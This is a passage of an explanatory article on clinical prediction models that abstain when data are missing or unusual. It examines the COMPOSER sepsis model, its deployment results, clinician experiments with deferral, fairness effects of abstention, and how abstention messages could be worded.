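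Each group also has to be large enough to give a precise error rate. If the model answers for 100 patients and its true error rate is 15 per cent, the measured rate has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. Hiding features in complete records provides more cases, but it has the same limitation as the deletion test. Two patients with four missing values each may lack very different tests, so a developer with enough data should also draw separate curves for the most common combinations of missing values.

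## Do people make better decisions when the model can abstain?

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to abstaining, assuming that someone else then handles the case. The actual loss depends on what that person does. A nurse who gets no prediction may examine the patient more closely, carry on as usual, or take the missing prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong. Only tests with real users can show which of these happens, and some of the few available come from sepsis prediction.

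### A sepsis model with an "indeterminate" output

COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, designed it to label a case "indeterminate" when the data are wrong, sparse or unlike those it learned from. Every hour it processes 34 vital signs and laboratory results, plus six background facts such as age, in three modules:

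1. The first module reduces the influence of old results. It multiplies each one by 2 / (1 + e^(α² × hours / 24)), where the network learns a separate α for each feature. If α is 1, a new result keeps its full value, a day-old result counts for 54 per cent and a two-day-old result for 24 per cent. An encoder then compresses everything into a code, a shorter list of numbers.
2. The second module compares this code with two reference sets of training records, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the code is more unusual than about 95 per cent of the records in each set, the case is indeterminate. This applies conformal prediction to the input instead of the answer.
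3. If the code resembles either set, the third module turns it into a risk of sepsis.

COMPOSER also imputes missing values, by carrying old values forward and filling the remaining gaps, mostly at the start of a stay, with averages. The second module therefore checks a record that is already filled in. The first module's down-weighting doesn't mark the averages as missing, because each average is zero after rescaling and multiplying it by a weight leaves it at zero.

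The choice of reference records determines how much missing data the model tolerates. Shashikumar and colleagues tried different limits on how many values a reference record could lack and how large the network's error on it could be. They kept the limits that gave the best F2 score, which penalises missed cases more than false alarms. If the reference sets contain mainly well-measured records, a record in which averages replace many missing values should look unusual. But the model has no explicit rule, such as abstaining when 20 results are missing, and a sparse record passes if its code resembles either set.

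The tests also left out the records with the most missing data. Predictions began two hours into an emergency visit and four hours into an intensive-care stay, and the researchers excluded patients with no heart rate or blood pressure recorded by then.

### How much of the fall in false alarms came from abstaining?

The study covered 515,720 patients from two American hospital systems, about 93,000 of them for training and the rest for testing. Each hour of a patient's stay is one prediction window, and COMPOSER abstained about half as often in windows with sepsis as in windows without:

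| | Indeterminate, no sepsis | Indeterminate, sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 25–28% | 12–14% |
| Emergency department | 14–16% | 7–10% |

In the median patient group, the model abstained on every septic window for only 1.1 per cent of patients with sepsis. Hourly predictions help keep this figure low, because a case that is indeterminate at 8.00 can get a prediction at 9.00, once a result has arrived.

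Shashikumar and colleagues compared COMPOSER with an ordinary neural network and with a commercial sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. The table gives false alarms per patient-hour and the share of alarms that were right:

| Test | Rival's false alarms | COMPOSER's false alarms | Rival's alarms right | COMPOSER's alarms right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, intensive care | 0.296 | 0.043 | 23.0% | 24.3% |
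| Neural network, emergency | 0.172 | 0.038 | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| Epic, intensive care | 0.132 | 0.029 | 31.2% | 35.5% |
| Epic, emergency | 0.050 | 0.047 | 35.9% | 20.8% |

At the rates in the first row, a 20-bed intensive-care unit would get fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. But in the emergency department, COMPOSER raised nearly as many false alarms as Epic's model, and a smaller share of its alarms were correct. Its alarms came earlier there, typically 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's.

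The first two rows are also hard to reconcile. If false alarms fell by 85 per cent and the share of alarms that were correct stayed about the same, true alarms must have fallen by nearly as much. Yet COMPOSER still had a sensitivity of 79 per cent in that test.

The models compared with COMPOSER differed from it in more than abstention. The ordinary network also lacked the module that discounts old results, and Epic's model came from another developer. The main comparison didn't include a version of COMPOSER with only the abstention module switched off, which would have isolated the effect of abstaining.

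By a rough calculation, abstention could explain the whole improvement in the first row, but only if practically every window COMPOSER declined would have raised a false alarm. The ordinary network raised a false alarm in 33 of every 100 windows without sepsis, and COMPOSER declined about 26 of every 100. If all 26 would have been false alarms, 7 would remain among the other 74 windows, or 9.5 per cent, close to COMPOSER's 9.3 per cent. If the declined windows were no more prone to false alarms than the rest, abstention would have removed only about a quarter of the false alarms.

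Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. The benefit to patients depends on that difference, because if staff treat an indeterminate result as a low score, it gives the same false reassurance as a filled-in normal value.

### Fewer deaths in two emergency departments

COMPOSER went live in two emergency departments in San Diego on 7 December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before that date with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. If a patient's score passed a threshold, an alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart. The nurse could reply that no infection was suspected, that treatment was already under way, or that she would notify a doctor immediately.

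After COMPOSER's launch, 9.5 per cent of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model of earlier trends, adjusted for factors such as season, age and severity, predicted 11.4 per cent without it. The difference is 1.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17 per cent, or about 22 fewer deaths. Staff also completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments for 53 per cent of patients, against an expected 48 per cent.

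The death rate before the launch was 10.3 per cent, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from the statistical model's prediction that the death rate would otherwise have risen. That prediction may be right, since the period after the launch was mostly winter, when sepsis is deadlier, but the result depends heavily on it. The fall was statistically significant at one hospital and not at the other.

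The alerts could also have changed which patients the study counted. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors took a blood culture and gave at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. If the alerts led doctors to do both for milder cases, the death rate would fall even if the alerts saved no one. The study counted 7.2 patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. That increase fits this explanation, but the season or the number of visitors could also have caused it. Organ-failure scores and lactate levels were about the same in both periods, which is evidence against the explanation.

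Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study can't credit abstention:

- Nurses got an alert only for a high score, so an indeterminate case produced the same silence as a low score. The study did not test how staff respond to "I don't know".
- The hospitals spent about six months preparing. They surveyed and trained nurses, had doctors review the predictions in a silent trial, and adjusted the software. Boussina and colleagues suggest that greater awareness of sepsis may have contributed.
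- Both departments started using the complete system, so there was no group with the same alerts but no abstention.

Abstention may still have helped indirectly. The departments had only 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and nurses closed 6 per cent of them without replying. In more than half of cases they chose to notify a doctor immediately, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. But nurses presumably chose that reply for the patients who looked sickest, so the alert may not have caused the faster treatment. The study also didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

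### Later versions

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version, COMPOSER-LLM, which alerts staff at once when the risk score is above 0.75. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model first searches the patient's notes for symptoms of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it. Another program then ranks the possible diagnoses, and the software sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

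In a six-week test on 754 emergency visits, 58 per cent of the alerts from the extended version of COMPOSER were right, compared with 25 per cent for COMPOSER alone. Both versions caught 71 per cent of sepsis cases. "Uncertain" here means that the score was near the threshold, not that values were missing. The system separately requires at least one vital sign and one laboratory result from the past 24 hours, so a patient with only a pulse reading would not qualify. Staff never saw the alerts, so the test couldn't measure any effect on patients.

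Boussina and colleagues called for randomised trials at several hospitals. No published trial appears to have given staff the same sepsis model with and without abstention yet. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, concludes that accurate prediction doesn't automatically benefit patients. It also finds that studies differ on who should receive an alert and what should happen next.

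### What clinicians did when software withheld a prediction

Researchers often estimate the value of abstention by simulation, assuming that when a model abstains, doctors decide as well as they would without any software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

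Each clinician treated nine simulated cases, based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes, each with its own treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD, a chronic lung disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, so each case required three decisions.

The first three cases came without software. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw a score from 0 to 100 for every cause, while 134 saw the same scores except where the software abstained. There, the screen displayed "the model defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose 28 of the 135 predictions to withhold, nearly all of them wrong. For those 28 conditions, the results were:

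| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong predictions clearly harmed decisions. Withholding them prevented the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Clinicians missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments when the software abstained than when they had no software. Jabbour and colleagues note that for respiratory failure, a missed treatment may be more harmful than an unneeded one.

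Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm they understood that a deferral was not evidence for or against a condition. Many may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the scores drew clinicians' attention to the conditions that had them and away from the one that didn't.

The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but overall accuracy with predictions withheld was not significantly below accuracy without software. The study tested each group against the cases without software but did not test the two groups against each other, so the improvement from 50 to 55 per cent could be due to chance. The cases without software always came first, so tiredness could have affected the later ones.

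The experiment favoured abstention because no real model can identify exactly which of its predictions are wrong. But it also put abstention at a disadvantage by counting only the conditions on which the software failed. Both groups also saw the software's other 107 predictions, 91 per cent of which were right.

The clinicians also saw the full case, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray. When software abstains because nobody has measured lactate, the doctor has no lactate result either. She may decide less well than these clinicians did, but unlike them, she can order the missing test.

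### Who is left without a prediction?

If software abstains when data are missing, it will abstain most for the people who get the fewest tests, who may already be getting less care. But imputation also affects these people more. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 patients, with 5 per cent unmeasured in the first and 20 per cent in the second. Abstaining leaves 50 people without a prediction in the first group and 200 in the second. In the earlier eight-feature example, filling the gaps with averages would give all of them a confident answer, and 27 per cent of those answers would be wrong, about 14 in the first group and 54 in the second. The inequality would remain, but the hospital would no longer have the abstentions it could count to measure it.

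Abstention is fairer only if the hospital follows up. Giving the 200 patients the missing tests directs resources to people who lacked them, but if the hospital has no spare capacity, those patients get neither a test nor a prediction.

A confidence threshold can widen accuracy gaps between groups even when no data are missing. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Abstaining on the least confident predictions always raised average accuracy, but the least accurate group improved less than the others or got worse. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent for the least accurate group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the next least accurate. When the task was to classify hair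 colour in photographs, accuracy for the least accurate group fell as the model abstained more.

This happens when a model makes confident errors about one group. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It is then confidently wrong about patients whose fluid nobody has treated yet. Suppose it answers for 100 such patients:

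| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 20 | 30 |
| Unsure | 40 | 10 |

Without abstention, 60 per cent of the network's answers are right. If it abstains whenever it is unsure, it keeps 50 answers, and only 40 per cent of them are right. Filling in missing inputs with averages can cause the same problem by making the network overconfident.

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for all groups. The method requires knowing each person's group during training, and equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that each group gets answers equally often.

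*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested three models that predict pupils' answers, set to abstain on about 20 per cent of cases. They abstained at similar rates for every gender category (19–22 per cent), but more often for older pupils, with rates of 15–18 per cent in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29 per cent in years 9 to 11. The paper doesn't consider this unfair, because the models abstained no more than the difficulty of each group's cases warranted, and it notes that separate thresholds could equalise the rates. In a hospital, the reason for the difficulty matters. If one group's cases are hard because its members have had fewer tests, lowering its threshold would give them more answers without adding any information.

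An institution could also use abstention as an excuse to refuse service. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a lender could train a model to report falsely low confidence for chosen applicants, but an auditor could detect this by checking whether the model is right more often than its confidence implies.

### What should an abstention message contain?

"The model defers to you" gives no reason for the abstention and suggests no action. A better message would name the missing values and the next step. For the emergency patient with only a heart rate, it might read:

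> **The software has not made a sepsis prediction. This does not mean the patient's risk is low.** Her heart rate was 110 at 14.05. Her temperature, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, white cell count, creatinine and lactate are missing. The next steps are to measure the four missing vital signs now, ask the doctor about a lactate test and, if she looks ill, assess her for sepsis without waiting for a prediction. About 1 in 10 patients in this department has sepsis. The software will try again at 15.00.

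The first line addresses the misreading that probably contributed to the missed treatments in the clinician experiment. The base rate needs its label because "10 per cent" alone would look like an estimate for the individual.

*SepsisLab* (2024) describes a system that estimates an average and a standard deviation for each missing value, calculates how much that uncertainty affects the predicted risk, and recommends the laboratory tests that would reduce it most. *Rethinking human-AI collaboration in complex medical decision making* (2024) presents the system's interface, which shows clinicians the patient's current and future risk with a list of suggested tests. The prediction updates when a result arrives, and clinicians can then order another test or make a decision.

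The message should put first the test most likely to change the patient's treatment, which may not be the one that reduces uncertainty most.

The right action also depends on why the software abstained. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues suggest sorting indeterminate cases by how much data is missing and by whether the risk score would have been high or low. They give ordering more tests as an example of a response. A hospital could fill in the rest like this:

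| | Few values missing | Many values missing |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | A doctor reviews an unusual patient | A doctor sees her now and orders the missing tests |
| **Low score** | Staff check for a wrong reading | Staff take the missing measurements before relying on the score |

The score itself should probably stay hidden when many values are missing, since it comes from filled-in data.

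If every abstention interrupted a nurse, she would soon ignore them, or they would pile up as the requests from Waymo's stalled cars did. COMPOSER abstained in about 15 per cent of the hourly windows without sepsis in emergency departments. With 20 patients, that is three abstentions an hour, or 72 a day, compared with about eight alerts a day in the two San Diego departments combined. Most abstentions could appear in the patient's chart without an alert, and the software could interrupt staff only when a missing result might change the treatment and nobody has ordered the test.

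Staff may also need practice with a model that abstains. In the clinician experiment, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among those who had never used decision-support software and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced users were older and more often physicians. Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training, which a hospital could combine with a trial of different wordings.

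Once the software is in use, the hospital should track how often it abstains and whether the tests it suggests get done. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues propose using weekly or monthly abstention rates to decide when a model needs retraining. A sudden rise in abstentions could also mean that a laboratory's results have stopped reaching the software, which retraining wouldn't fix.
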